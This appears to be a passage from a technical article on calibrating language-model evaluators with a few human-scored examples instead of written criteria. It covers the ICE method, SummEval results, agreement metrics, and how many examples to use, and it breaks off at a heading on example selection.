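# Calibrating language-model evaluators with a few human-scored examples and no written criteria

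## Grading by example instead of by written criteria

A language model used to grade text is called an evaluator. A user gives it a text, such as a summary, a translation or a student's essay, and asks for a score. Usually the prompt also describes what deserves a high score and what deserves a low one. Instead of these criteria, the prompt can include a few texts with the scores people gave them, but no explanation of the scores, and the model then grades the new text consistently with those examples.

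People turned to language models for grading because human grading is slow, expensive and hard to scale, and older automatic measures are crude. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that this misses deeper qualities and works badly for tasks like story writing. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of grading 1,600 summaries at about $3.20 with a model and 10 to 20 times as much with human graders.

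In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language model as an evaluator. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a language-model evaluator against human judgments.

### One summary, graded three ways

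For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human scores for summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Experts and crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each of these named qualities is called an aspect.

One of the articles is about a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist filmed him. A system's summary of it includes the sentence "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Suppose an evaluator has to score its consistency.

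The usual prompt gives the aspect together with criteria, a written statement of what earns a high or low score. Many papers call the criteria a rubric and the aspect a dimension or an axis. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* uses criteria under which a consistent summary reproduces the article's facts accurately and makes nothing up, while fluency concerns the grammar and wording of single sentences. The manhole sentence therefore loses points for consistency but hardly any for fluency.

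A shorter prompt only names the aspect, such as "Rate the consistency of this summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best)." Gu and colleagues reprint a template of this type, with slots for four aspect names and no definitions. The model has to supply the meaning. "Consistency" could mean agreement with the article, the absence of contradictions inside the summary, or an even style.

The remaining option is to omit the instructions. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, built prompts from a few graded summaries, each presented as an article, its summary, and the word "Consistency" followed by a human score. The prompt ends with a new article, its summary and the word "Consistency", and the model fills in the score. Each graded entry is a scored example, which consists of a source, an output made from it, and the score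 that people gave the output. The example pool is the larger set of graded items from which the user picks the scored examples.

For the guard story, such a prompt might open with another system's summary of the same article. That summary contains a sentence ending in "caught on camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency. The repeated word is a useful clue that broken sentences apparently do not lower the consistency score. A second example could be a summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao, which the experts rated 5.0 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. This example is much harder to learn from, because the text reads smoothly and the 2.0 does not show which claim the experts objected to.

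Even this prompt contains some description, because it still uses the aspect's name as a label. *A Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Evaluation Functions for Research Question Extraction Task* (Fujisaki, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) lists the method as having neither aspect nor criteria, and describes it as teaching the model "evaluation tendencies" through examples. That is a fair account of the instructions, but the model does not start from the scores alone, because it has seen words like "consistency" many times in training.

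Many studies described as "few-shot" grading (a "shot" is an example) are even further from using examples alone. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) has a step called few-shot calibration, in which the model received about three human-scored application essays for each of three performance levels. The same prompt included the complete rubric, and the researchers reworded it until the model scored those essays correctly. If agreement with human scorers improves under such a procedure, the improvement may come from the examples, the rubric, or the rewording.

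A few examples can steer a language model because of in-context learning, in which the model adapts to a task from the prompt alone. A language model works by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, and using the model does not change them. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so when it contains several inputs, each followed by a certain kind of output, the most likely continuation after one more input is another output of that kind. The adaptation lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, so the user has to send them again with every new text. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights and generally takes far more graded data.

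### What counts as matching human scores

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Here it means bringing an evaluator's scores into line with the scores that people would give. In much of machine learning, it means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that gives a hundred verdicts at 70% confidence and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated in this second sense, even though thirty of its verdicts are wrong.

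*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports both quantities for Jev, one of its evaluators, which returns probabilities instead of text. On two datasets with yes-or-no criteria, Jev's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was fairly small, between 0.056 and 0.096. Seven other datasets used ordered score levels, and on six of them Jev scored texts lower on average than the annotators did. Only this difference in average scores matters for what follows.

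Matching people's scores has two parts, order and level. An evaluator gets the order right if it ranks the better texts above the worse ones. It gets the level right if it gives a 4 to a text that people would score 4.

Rank correlation measures how closely two lists of scores agree on the order of the same items. Spearman's version, written ρ, replaces each score by its rank in its own list and then correlates the ranks. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's version, τ, takes the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Both run from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order, with values near 0 when the lists are unrelated. Fujisaki and colleagues found correlations near 0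 when they gave GPT-4o five scored examples and no criteria, and had it grade research questions that a model had extracted from papers. The Spearman correlations with human scores on three aspects were −0.10, 0.10 and 0.13. Most of the methods with written criteria also did poorly on that task.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the evaluator's score and the human score, ignoring direction. The average of the signed gaps is the bias, which shows whether the evaluator is lenient or harsh overall.

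Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, corrected for chance. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between scores of the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

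Suppose people score four texts 2, 4, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale. One evaluator scores the same texts 5, 7, 8 and 10, and another scores them 7, 5, 4 and 2.

| Evaluator's scores | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Bias | Mean absolute error | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +3 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 7, 5, 4, 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 3 | −0.75 |

The evaluator in the top row has a perfect rank correlation but scores every text 3 points too high. This does no harm when picking the best of the four, but with a pass mark of 6, the evaluator passes three texts where people would pass one. The evaluator in the bottom row ranks the texts in exactly the reverse order, yet it has the same mean absolute error, and its bias is zero because its errors cancel.

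Judging an evaluator by its bias alone can also mislead on real data, though less severely. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had models rate the sentiment of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, using 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to long criteria with examples. The average bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.07 points. Two older classifiers that work from word lists and rules had less bias, 0.05 and 0.02 points, but made larger errors on individual sentences.

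A claim that an evaluator "agrees with people" means little unless one knows how agreement was measured. Jain and colleagues compared their example-only evaluator's scores with human scores using Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, and they note that its scores may be "calibrated differently" from human ones and still rank the summaries correctly. These correlations show how closely the evaluator's ranking matches the human ranking, but not whether its scores are as high or low as human scores.

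It also matters who gives the scores. The crowd workers in *SummEval* gave the manhole summary 3.4 for consistency and the experts gave it 2.0, so no evaluator can match both. Agreement among annotators varies with the aspect they rate, too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an alpha of 0.86 among the people who rated sentiment and 0.68 among those who rated toxicity.

### Why leave the criteria out

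A sentence of definition can clear up a lot. The best argument for leaving it out is that annotators often cannot state their standard, or cannot do so until they have applied it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build evaluators with a tool that collected their criteria and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs.

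*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that criteria changed once evaluators had seen outputs, but questions whether this reveals a standard they already held. They may instead be reacting to quirks of the particular texts in front of them. If they are discovering a standard they already held, their scores contain knowledge that the written criteria don't yet include, but if they are reacting to quirks, the scores depend partly on which texts were sampled. And if the standard shifts during grading, early and late scores follow different rules, and a prompt that mixes them will be inconsistent.

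School examinations are a more settled case. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) separates the official marking guidelines from the habits that markers build up over years: what counts as sufficient evidence, which misconceptions are common, and how much credit a half-right answer usually gets. These habits, which the paper describes as close to tacit knowledge, still show in the marks.

Where guidelines exist, they tend to be incomplete. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 guidelines for human evaluation from conference papers published between 2020 and 2022, and their annotators found defects in 77% of them. The most common were ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. An evaluator given such a guideline word for word has the same gaps in its instructions that the original annotators had to fill somehow.

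Rao and Callison-Burch may have observed this. They gave Jev and three language models written criteria without examples, and all four scored below the annotators on six of the seven datasets with ordered levels. The gap was widest on essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of the annotators' scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any of these evaluators' scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the annotators followed conventions that the criteria don't mention. They call this explanation exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. They used their own versions of the criteria, not the texts that the annotators had read. Nearly half of the average human scores on the essays fell halfway between two levels, and rounding them up increased the share at the top. Perplexity's Decider, a second model that returns probabilities, came close to human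 accuracy on the essays with the same criteria. One way to test the explanation would be to add graded essays to the prompt, which they did not do.

The last reason is practical. Scores can outlive the instructions behind them. Of 677 papers with human evaluation that Ruan and colleagues examined, only 202 had released their guidelines. Some of the rest surely sit on someone's hard drive, but a person who downloads the scores years later may have nothing else to go on. For such a dataset, scored examples are a way to use the old standard without having to reconstruct it. (One can also have a model draft criteria from the scores, which is a different use of the same labels.)

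Leaving criteria out has a drawback, though. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from the social sciences in which measurement starts from a defined concept, moves to an indicator of that concept, and ends in scores. The scores are valid if one can interpret them in terms of the concept. On this view, an example-only evaluator lacks the defined concept. One can check whether its scores agree with the annotators', but without a written definition one cannot check whether the annotators were measuring the right thing, and a person who receives a bad grade has no stated standard to dispute.

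Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much of the standard the examples convey. The manhole summary's 2.0 could reflect a rule that deducts three points for any false statement, a rule that does so only for absurd ones, or no single rule at all, since the score is an average over experts who may have disagreed. Jain and colleagues gave their model four such scores by default, so the question is how much four scores can convey about a standard that the annotators themselves might struggle to put into words.

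## How a prompt of scored examples produces a score

In 2023, Jain and colleagues built ICE (In-Context learning-based Evaluator) on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model is long out of date, but ICE is still a good example of how scored examples produce a score, because its prompt contains almost nothing else.

### From the prompt to a number

ICE grades each aspect with a separate prompt. The consistency prompt shows four graded summaries with their articles, then a new article and summary, and ends with "Consistency:" with no score after it.

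The scores in the prompt run from 0 to 1 instead of SummEval's 1 to 5. If they were converted linearly, with 1 becoming 0 and 5 becoming 1, the manhole summary's 2.0 would appear as 0.25.

To fill in the missing score, the model computes a probability for every token (a short string such as a word or a few digits) that could come next. Since a decimal has followed "Consistency:" four times, most of the probability should fall on tokens that begin a decimal. The most probable decimal depends on the new summary, the scores in the examples, and what the model associates with the word "consistency".

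The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens. Jain and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always takes the most probable token and the same prompt leads to the same score. The model writes the digits without first writing an explanation, and a short program reads them as a number, which is the grade.

Always taking the most probable score discards information. Suppose that for one summary the model puts 40% on 1.0, 30% on 0.67 and 30% on 0.33. ICE returns 1.0, although the probability-weighted average is 0.70. A second summary for which the model puts 90% on 1.0 gets the same score. Some other evaluators avoid this by sampling many scores at a higher temperature and averaging them. Fujisaki and colleagues used 20 samples per text for two such methods.

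Only the consistency prompt includes the article. The fluency and coherence prompts contain just the summaries and their scores, so a fluency prompt for the guard story would have no information about what happened outside the palace. For relevance, ICE replaces the article with a reference summary. This changes the task somewhat. Jain and colleagues define relevance as capturing the important information in the source, but the evaluator can only check whether a summary agrees with one writer's selection from that source. A summary that makes a different and equally sensible selection may lose points. The SummEval annotators scored relevance against the article itself. (Most trained evaluators of relevance also rely on a reference, as Jain and colleagues point out.)

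Jain and colleagues used four examples because GPT-3's context window, the most text the model can take in at once, could fit only four with whole articles. They used four for the shorter prompts as well.

### The test on SummEval

Jain and colleagues randomly set aside four of SummEval's 100 articles, each with 16 summaries, as a pool of examples. That put 64 summaries in the pool and left 1,536 for testing. Each prompt used one summary from each of the four articles. No test article appeared among the examples, so ICE could not have learned how to grade a summary from a scored summary of the same article.

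The use of human scores of real system outputs was deliberate. Several trained evaluators learn instead from good summaries that a program has damaged, and the errors the program introduces often differ from those that summarization systems make.

ICE was compared with three other automatic evaluators. CTC measures how well the information in a summary aligns with the source or a reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary, given the source or a reference. UniEval uses a model trained to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary?"

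All the correlations are at "summary level". For SummEval, this usually means correlating the evaluator's scores with the human scores across the 16 summaries of each article, then averaging the correlations over all articles (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025, *HPSS*). An evaluator can therefore do well even if it is much harsher on some articles than on others.

| Aspect (ρ / τ) | CTC | BARTScore | UniEval | ICE, random examples | ICE, stratified examples |
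|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | – | 0.445 / 0.340 | 0.591 / 0.424 | 0.476 / 0.388 | 0.497 / 0.387 |
| Consistency | 0.425 / 0.340 | 0.380 / 0.314 | 0.433 / 0.348 | 0.486 / 0.466 | 0.298 / 0.263 |
| Fluency | – | 0.345 / 0.283 | 0.445 / 0.349 | 0.366 / 0.328 | 0.397 / 0.348 |
| Relevance | 0.495 / 0.364 | 0.357 / 0.274 | 0.473 / 0.343 | 0.467 / 0.384 | 0.485 / 0.396 |

Jain and colleagues report a new state of the art on consistency and relevance. With random examples, the consistency result holds for both Spearman correlation and Kendall's τ, but the relevance result holds only for Kendall's τ, since CTC has the highest Spearman correlation. UniEval is clearly ahead on coherence and ahead by a smaller margin on fluency. These results are still impressive for an evaluator that needed four scored summaries and no training.

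Jain and colleagues tested ICE's lead over UniEval on 1,000 random selections of 80% of the test set. At a significance level of 0.05, ICE with random examples beat UniEval on consistency by both Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, and on relevance by Kendall's τ. The result for relevance by Spearman's ρ was inconclusive. This procedure varies the test summaries but keeps the same four examples. In a separate experiment, ICE graded the same 200 summaries with three random sets of examples, and the correlation for a single aspect varied by up to about 7 points, presumably meaning 0.07. ICE's lead on consistency is 0.053 in Spearman's ρ, so an unlucky draw of examples could have erased it. The lead of 0.118 in Kendall's τ is safer. Jain and colleagues call ICE robust to the choice of examples, which seems slightly too strong a claim to base on three draws.

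ICE's task also differs from the annotators' task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that SummEval's annotators assessed five summaries side by side, whereas language-model evaluators usually see one summary or a pair. A human score of 0.67 may partly reflect that a summary was worse than the others of the same article. ICE's prompt contains one summary each of four unrelated articles, so it leaves out the other summaries that may have affected each score.

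### Random against stratified examples

The table has two columns for ICE because Jain and colleagues chose the examples in two ways. In random sampling, they drew one of the 16 summaries of each pool article. In stratified sampling, they divided the scale into four equal ranges and looked for one summary with a score in each range, again from different articles. If a range was empty, they used a summary from another range instead.

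Stratified sampling, which shows the model bad, middling and good summaries, raised the Spearman correlation by 0.02 to 0.03 on three aspects, but lowered it from 0.486 to 0.298 on consistency.

Jain and colleagues attribute the drop to the distribution of human scores. Most SummEval summaries have perfect or nearly perfect human scores for consistency, so four random examples tend to have high scores, and the model, like the annotators, gives mostly high scores. Stratified examples include low scores far more often than the full dataset does, which pulled the model's scores towards the middle of the scale.

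Human scores for coherence and relevance are spread out, so both procedures pick similar examples, which would explain why the results barely differ. Fluency fits this explanation less well, because its scores are also bunched at the top, yet stratified sampling did no harm. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a firm standard for fluency in training, which the examples hardly changed.

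Their explanation accounts for the level of the scores, but it is less clear why a shift in level should lower a rank correlation. Ties may be part of the reason. For example, people might give 14 of an article's 16 summaries a perfect score and the other 2 the same low score. An evaluator that gives exactly the same scores has a Spearman correlation of 1, and a Kendall correlation of 1 in the common version that adjusts for ties. A second evaluator puts the same two summaries at the bottom but gives each of the other 14 a slightly different score. It never ranks a worse summary above a better one, but its correlations are only 0.57 and 0.48 because it makes distinctions that the annotators did not make.

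An evaluator that has seen nearly perfect examples and answers "1.0" most of the time avoids this penalty. ICE's results are compatible with this behavior. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations move closer together when both lists of scores consist mostly of ties, and for ICE with random examples they are 0.486 and 0.466 on consistency, against 0.433 and 0.348 for UniEval. So some of the advantage of random examples may come from giving the top score as often as the annotators did, rather than from finding false statements more reliably. Jain and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

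Random sampling can miss low-scoring examples, leaving the model without a reference for scoring bad summaries. The four random examples for coherence all scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the evaluator's scores clustered in that range. This could matter more than the average correlation to a user who wants to catch the occasional terrible summary. Jain and colleagues still recommend random sampling in general because it did only slightly worse on the other aspects, though later work on choosing examples complicates that advice.

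Random sampling needs human scores for only the four summaries in the prompt. Stratified sampling needs scores for a larger pool, because one has to know which summaries are bad before including them.

Jain and colleagues also varied the number of examples, using random sampling and 200 test summaries. More examples improved the correlations for coherence and relevance but not for consistency or fluency. They again attributed this to the score distributions, because when nearly all scores are near the top, another example usually repeats what the model has already seen. Even for coherence and relevance, ICE came close to some of the weaker trained evaluators with a single example. A model can't learn much about a standard from one score, so it must have had a good idea of the task beforehand.

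### Grading summaries by GPT-3

SummEval's summaries came from older systems. By 2023, people preferred the summaries that GPT-3 wrote without any task-specific training, but the usual automatic measures scored them below those of other systems. Jain and colleagues tested whether ICE also underrated GPT-3's summaries. For 100 news articles, three annotators scored each summary by GPT-3 and two other models, BRIO and T0, from 1 to 5 on the four aspects.

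| System | Human average (1–5) | ICE average (0–1) | ROUGE-L | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.80 | 0.937 | 22.09 | −1.25 |
| BRIO | 4.65 | 0.929 | 28.20 | −0.71 |
| T0 | 4.27 | 0.904 | 26.63 | −0.96 |

ICE ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators, overall and on every aspect. ROUGE-L and BARTScore ranked GPT-3 last. Jain and colleagues argue that most automatic measures give higher scores to summaries that resemble the reference summaries, which GPT-3 had not learned to imitate, while ICE uses a reference only to score relevance.

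That is plausible, but three systems can be ranked in only six orders, and some of the margins are tiny. On fluency, ICE gave GPT-3 0.994 and BRIO 0.993. The evaluator also belonged to the GPT-3 family, and earlier studies reviewed by Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that language models tend to favor their own outputs. Such a preference would also have put GPT-3 first, though it would not explain why ICE agreed with people in placing BRIO above T0.

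ICE's scores match the order of the annotators' scores better than their levels. On coherence, the annotators scored GPT-3 0.70 points above T0, or 17.5% of their 1-to-5 scale. ICE's average scores for the two systems differed by 0.018, or 1.8% of its scale, which alone would make the systems look almost equally coherent.

### From news to research questions

Fujisaki and colleagues tested the method on a much harder task. They had GPT-4 write three versions of the research question for each of 104 papers on language technology, using prompts of different quality so that the results would range from poor to good. Ideally, a question had the form "Can this problem be solved by this method?" Two machine-learning researchers and a graduate student scored the 312 questions, giving 0 to 2 points for capturing the paper's problem, 0 to 2 for capturing its method, and 0 or 1 for following this form.

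They then ran ICE with GPT-4o and five scored examples, along with seven other evaluators whose prompts included instructions and criteria. ICE's Spearman correlations were −0.096 for the problem, 0.101 for the method and 0.126 for the form. With around 217 test items, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.13 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so none of the three is clearly different from zero.

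The first possible cause is noise in the human scores. Fujisaki and colleagues could not get adequate agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, so they kept the scores that at least two of the three annotators shared, which left 217 of the 312 questions. Random scores would often meet this requirement. If three people choose at random among three levels, at least two of them agree 78% of the time on one scale and 60% of the time on two scales at once. On a yes-or-no score, two of three always agree. If the 217 are the questions with a majority on every score, the share of 69.5% is not far above what random scoring would produce. No evaluator can correlate strongly with scores that are mostly noise, and such scores would also make poor examples for the prompt.

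The other evaluators' results support this explanation for two of the three aspects. The best of them reached 0.214 on the problem score, and none exceeded 0.139 on the form, where ICE ranked second. Fujisaki and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-7b, on their human scores, but its correlations stayed between −0.18 and 0.17 even with up to 90% of the data used for training. This is a weak test because the model was small and made only one pass over the data, but it suggests that a shortage of examples was not ICE's only problem.

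Noise in the human labels can't explain ICE's method score, though. Another evaluator reached 0.493 on method against the same labels, so they contained a pattern that ICE missed. That evaluator had written criteria and a list of evaluation steps, analyzed the text before scoring it, and took 20 samples per question. Any of these could account for the difference. Fujisaki and colleagues stress the evaluation steps, which resembled the procedure their annotators had followed.

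Some of the annotators' rules would also be hard to guess from five examples, because an example scored 1 is compatible with dozens of possible rules. For instance, a question that only named a method earned partial credit, and for the problem score, a question had to capture the paper's specific problem rather than the field's general one. The criteria in the other evaluators' prompts left these rules out too, and covered only whether the question described the problem or the method "accurately and sufficiently".

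A last possible reason is the change of model. Text-davinci-003 continued the text it received, which suits a prompt that ends where the score should go. GPT-4o is a chat model and may reply in sentences. Fujisaki and colleagues extracted scores with a program that looked for a number after words like "Score" or "Rating" and otherwise took the first whole number in the reply, so a stray number could have become the score. They do not print their ICE prompt or the replies to it, so it is unclear whether or how often this happened.

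The experiment suggests that ICE's results on news summaries may not carry over to specialized texts. It is weaker evidence against scored examples in general, because most of the evaluators with criteria also failed on the same data.

### The aspect's name as a hidden criterion

ICE's prompt describes the aspect only by name, but a name can guide a model almost as well as a definition. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged texts in 18 ways, for example by misspelling words, swapping sentences or reversing a fact. They had GPT-3.5 score the original and damaged texts on 11 aspects, without scored examples. For each aspect they wrote five descriptions. The shortest did little more than restate the term, as in fluency "measures whether the target is fluent", and the longest defined each score. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically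 with all five. Hu and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on the term and that their definitions were close to the meaning it already associated with the term. Longer definitions did help with unusual terms such as "non-hallucination". Human annotators, by contrast, scored differently depending on the description.

If the same holds for ICE, the model learned less from the four examples than the prompt suggests. It could take the meaning of "consistency" from the word itself and use the examples mainly for the format and level of the scores, which fits the good results with a single example. The criterion's name could then mislead the model when annotators used a common word in an uncommon way, because the examples would need to outweigh the model's existing associations with the word.

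The choice of inputs is also a hint about how to score. When a prompt places an article above every summary, comparing the two is an obvious basis for the score. Leaving the article out prevents that comparison, which can be useful. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, reversing a fact lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by an average of 2.80 points, although the sentences were as fluent as before. They attribute the drop to the model being too sensitive to conflicts between a text and its source. ICE's fluency prompt doesn't include the source, so the summary can't conflict with it.

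One could measure the effect of the word "Consistency" by replacing it with a neutral label such as "Score" and leaving the examples unchanged. Jain and colleagues did not try this, so their results do not separate the effect of the word from that of the examples.

An evaluator can still need written criteria when its prompt names the quality to be scored. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing the criteria from the prompt lowered the correlation with human scores for every evaluator model tested. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five. Wen and colleagues searched thousands of possible prompts on several datasets and found that human-written criteria improved correlations by an average of about 0.01 over no criteria, far less than the variation between tasks. The best prompt they found for scoring the coherence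 of dialogues had no criteria.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated ICE's experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. An exact repetition is impossible because text-davinci-003 shut down on 4 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* list. The method's code repository, *In-Context Evaluation (ICE)*, has only a note that detailed steps for reproducing the results will follow soon. Small differences between published numbers deserve some distrust because *AllSummedUp* (2025) reran six evaluation methods on SummEval, including some that use language models, and got markedly different results from those published.

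Some researchers still put human scores in the prompt. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an evaluator of short stories built from 97 stories with human ratings. The scored examples came from 20% of the stories. The other 80% were held-out items, meaning human-scored texts that never enter the prompt and are used only to test the evaluator. The prompt also assigns the model a series of personas, so the study does not test the effect of examples alone.

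The same is true of the experiments closest to a replication. Hu et al. and Wen et al. added scored examples to prompts that already had criteria and asked for an analysis before the score. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) removed three scored examples from an essay-grading prompt for Llama 4 but kept the scoring rubric. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a bare instruction with longer prompts that included examples, using ten recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

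| Experiment | Measure | Without examples | With examples | What else was in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: SummEval, GPT-3.5 | Pearson correlation | 0.52 | 0.37 with one, 0.49 with five | criteria, analysis first |
| Wen and colleagues: SummEval, GPT-4o-mini | Spearman's ρ | 0.513 | 0.532 | criteria, analysis first |
| Wen and colleagues: SummEval, Qwen2.5-14B | Spearman's ρ | 0.528 | 0.512 | criteria, analysis first |
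| *MMI Scoring*: student essays, Llama 4 | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.503 | 0.663 | rubric |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff: sentiment, ten models | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.963–0.964 | 0.963–0.964 | longer instructions, only in the prompts with examples |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff: toxicity, ten models | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.910 | 0.941 | longer instructions, only in the prompts with examples |

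(Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and, like Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences, punishes large gaps most.)

On news summaries, adding examples to a prompt that already had criteria hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 confused the aspects and so used the examples poorly. Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other datasets of dialogues, stories and descriptions of hotels and restaurants. Across these and SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, the examples raised the average correlation in seven of ten cases, with changes between −0.016 and +0.032. The effect also varied by aspect. With GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, the correlation for fluency rose from 0.431 to 0.522, while the correlation for coherence fell from 0.581 to 0.554.

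The results on Vaugrante and Hagendorff's two tasks fit the idea that a familiar name can serve as a definition. For sentiment, a prompt with little more than the name and the scale produced scores so close to people's that examples and longer instructions could improve them very little. People disagree more about toxicity, and the most detailed prompts for that task raised agreement with human scores and reduced the average size of the bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. Because the instructions grew along with the examples, either may have caused the improvement.

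The essay experiment best isolates the effect of the examples because the rubric stayed the same, and it shows by far the largest effect. With the examples, Llama 4 agreed with the human scores more closely than the two human raters agreed with each other (0.530). Essay marks depend on the conventions of a particular examination, which an aspect's name or a rubric may not include, so one would expect a few graded essays to help most here.

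## How many examples to show, and which

A user grading with scored examples has to decide how many to include, which texts to use, what order to put them in, and what mix of scores to show. These choices are hard to separate, because adding a fifth example also changes the mix of scores and which score comes last. Most recent experiments also keep written criteria in the prompt.

### Number

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of very long prompts in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* They had GPT-4o grade, on a scale of 1 to 10, another model's answers to 200 school maths problems, with up to 128 graded answers in the prompt. The prompt also listed qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth. The grades in the examples, and the reasons given for them, came from a model that had graded without examples, and the test used no human scores.

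Song and colleagues ran the evaluator twice and counted how often an answer got the same grade both times. Without examples, nearly half of the grades differed between runs. The more graded examples the prompt contained, the more often the two runs matched. But consistent grades aren't necessarily accurate, since an evaluator that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly consistent. They argue that consistency is enough because fully accurate grades are out of reach, which is hard to accept if the aim is to match human grades. They also checked the quality of the evaluator's explanations, but again they used GPT-4o to do it.

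Newer experiments with human labels use fewer examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models sort political texts into categories, using the codebook written for human coders and the human-labeled texts most similar to the one being sorted. It is one of the few recent studies that vary the number of examples in small steps, though the task is not grading. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, graded 101 school-leaving exams on the Austrian scale from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). Their prompt contained the official rubric and the most similar exams with their human grades.

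| Experiment | Also in the prompt | Measure | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: reports of violence, 12 categories, Mistral-7B | codebook | Weighted F1 | 0.548 | 0.744 with 3, 0.767 with 8, 0.774 with 20 |
| Mishra and colleagues: party manifestos, 49 categories, Mistral-7B | codebook | Weighted F1 | 0.404 | 0.549 with 3, 0.551 with 8, 0.546 with 20 |
| Kubesch and colleagues: final exam grade, Llama 3.3 70B | rubric | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.29 | 0.48 with 1, 0.47 with 4, 0.38 with 7 |

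(Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1. It rewards a model for finding the members of each category and penalizes it for putting other texts there.)

In all three rows, the first few examples account for most of the gain. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) tested only one larger set, which had twelve graded essays, two for each score level. Adding them raised a single model's agreement with human scores from a kappa of 0.57 to 0.72. The share of exactly matching scores rose less, from 49% to 54%, so smaller errors must account for much of the improvement.

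More examples can also make an evaluator worse. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, average agreement on one question rose from 0.215 without examples to 0.363 with three, and then fell with four or five. The researchers noticed that with four or more examples, the model's scores drifted toward the score of the last one. The decline may therefore be due to the order of the examples as well as their number.

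Kubesch and colleagues suspect the length of the prompt instead. In a second set of experiments, they showed the model either three or five graded exams. They report that three worked better for the longer of the two exam texts and five for the shorter one. Their full results support only the claim about the longer text, since five examples gave a lower kappa than three on every section of both texts. They then combined the two settings, with three examples for the long text and five for the short one. This run apparently used the same examples as before, yet some of its kappas differ from the earlier ones by 0.14 or 0.15. The drop from 0.48 to 0.38 in the table may therefore be noise, though the rise from 0.29 to 0.48 is less likely to be.

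The useful number of examples also depends on how one picks them. *SteLLA* (2025) tested a GPT-4 grading system with two ways of picking examples. When they were drawn from groups of similar answers, four worked best. Without the grouping, six did much better than one, and ten were hardly better than six. A well-chosen set seems to need fewer examples, perhaps because they repeat each other less.

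### Selection

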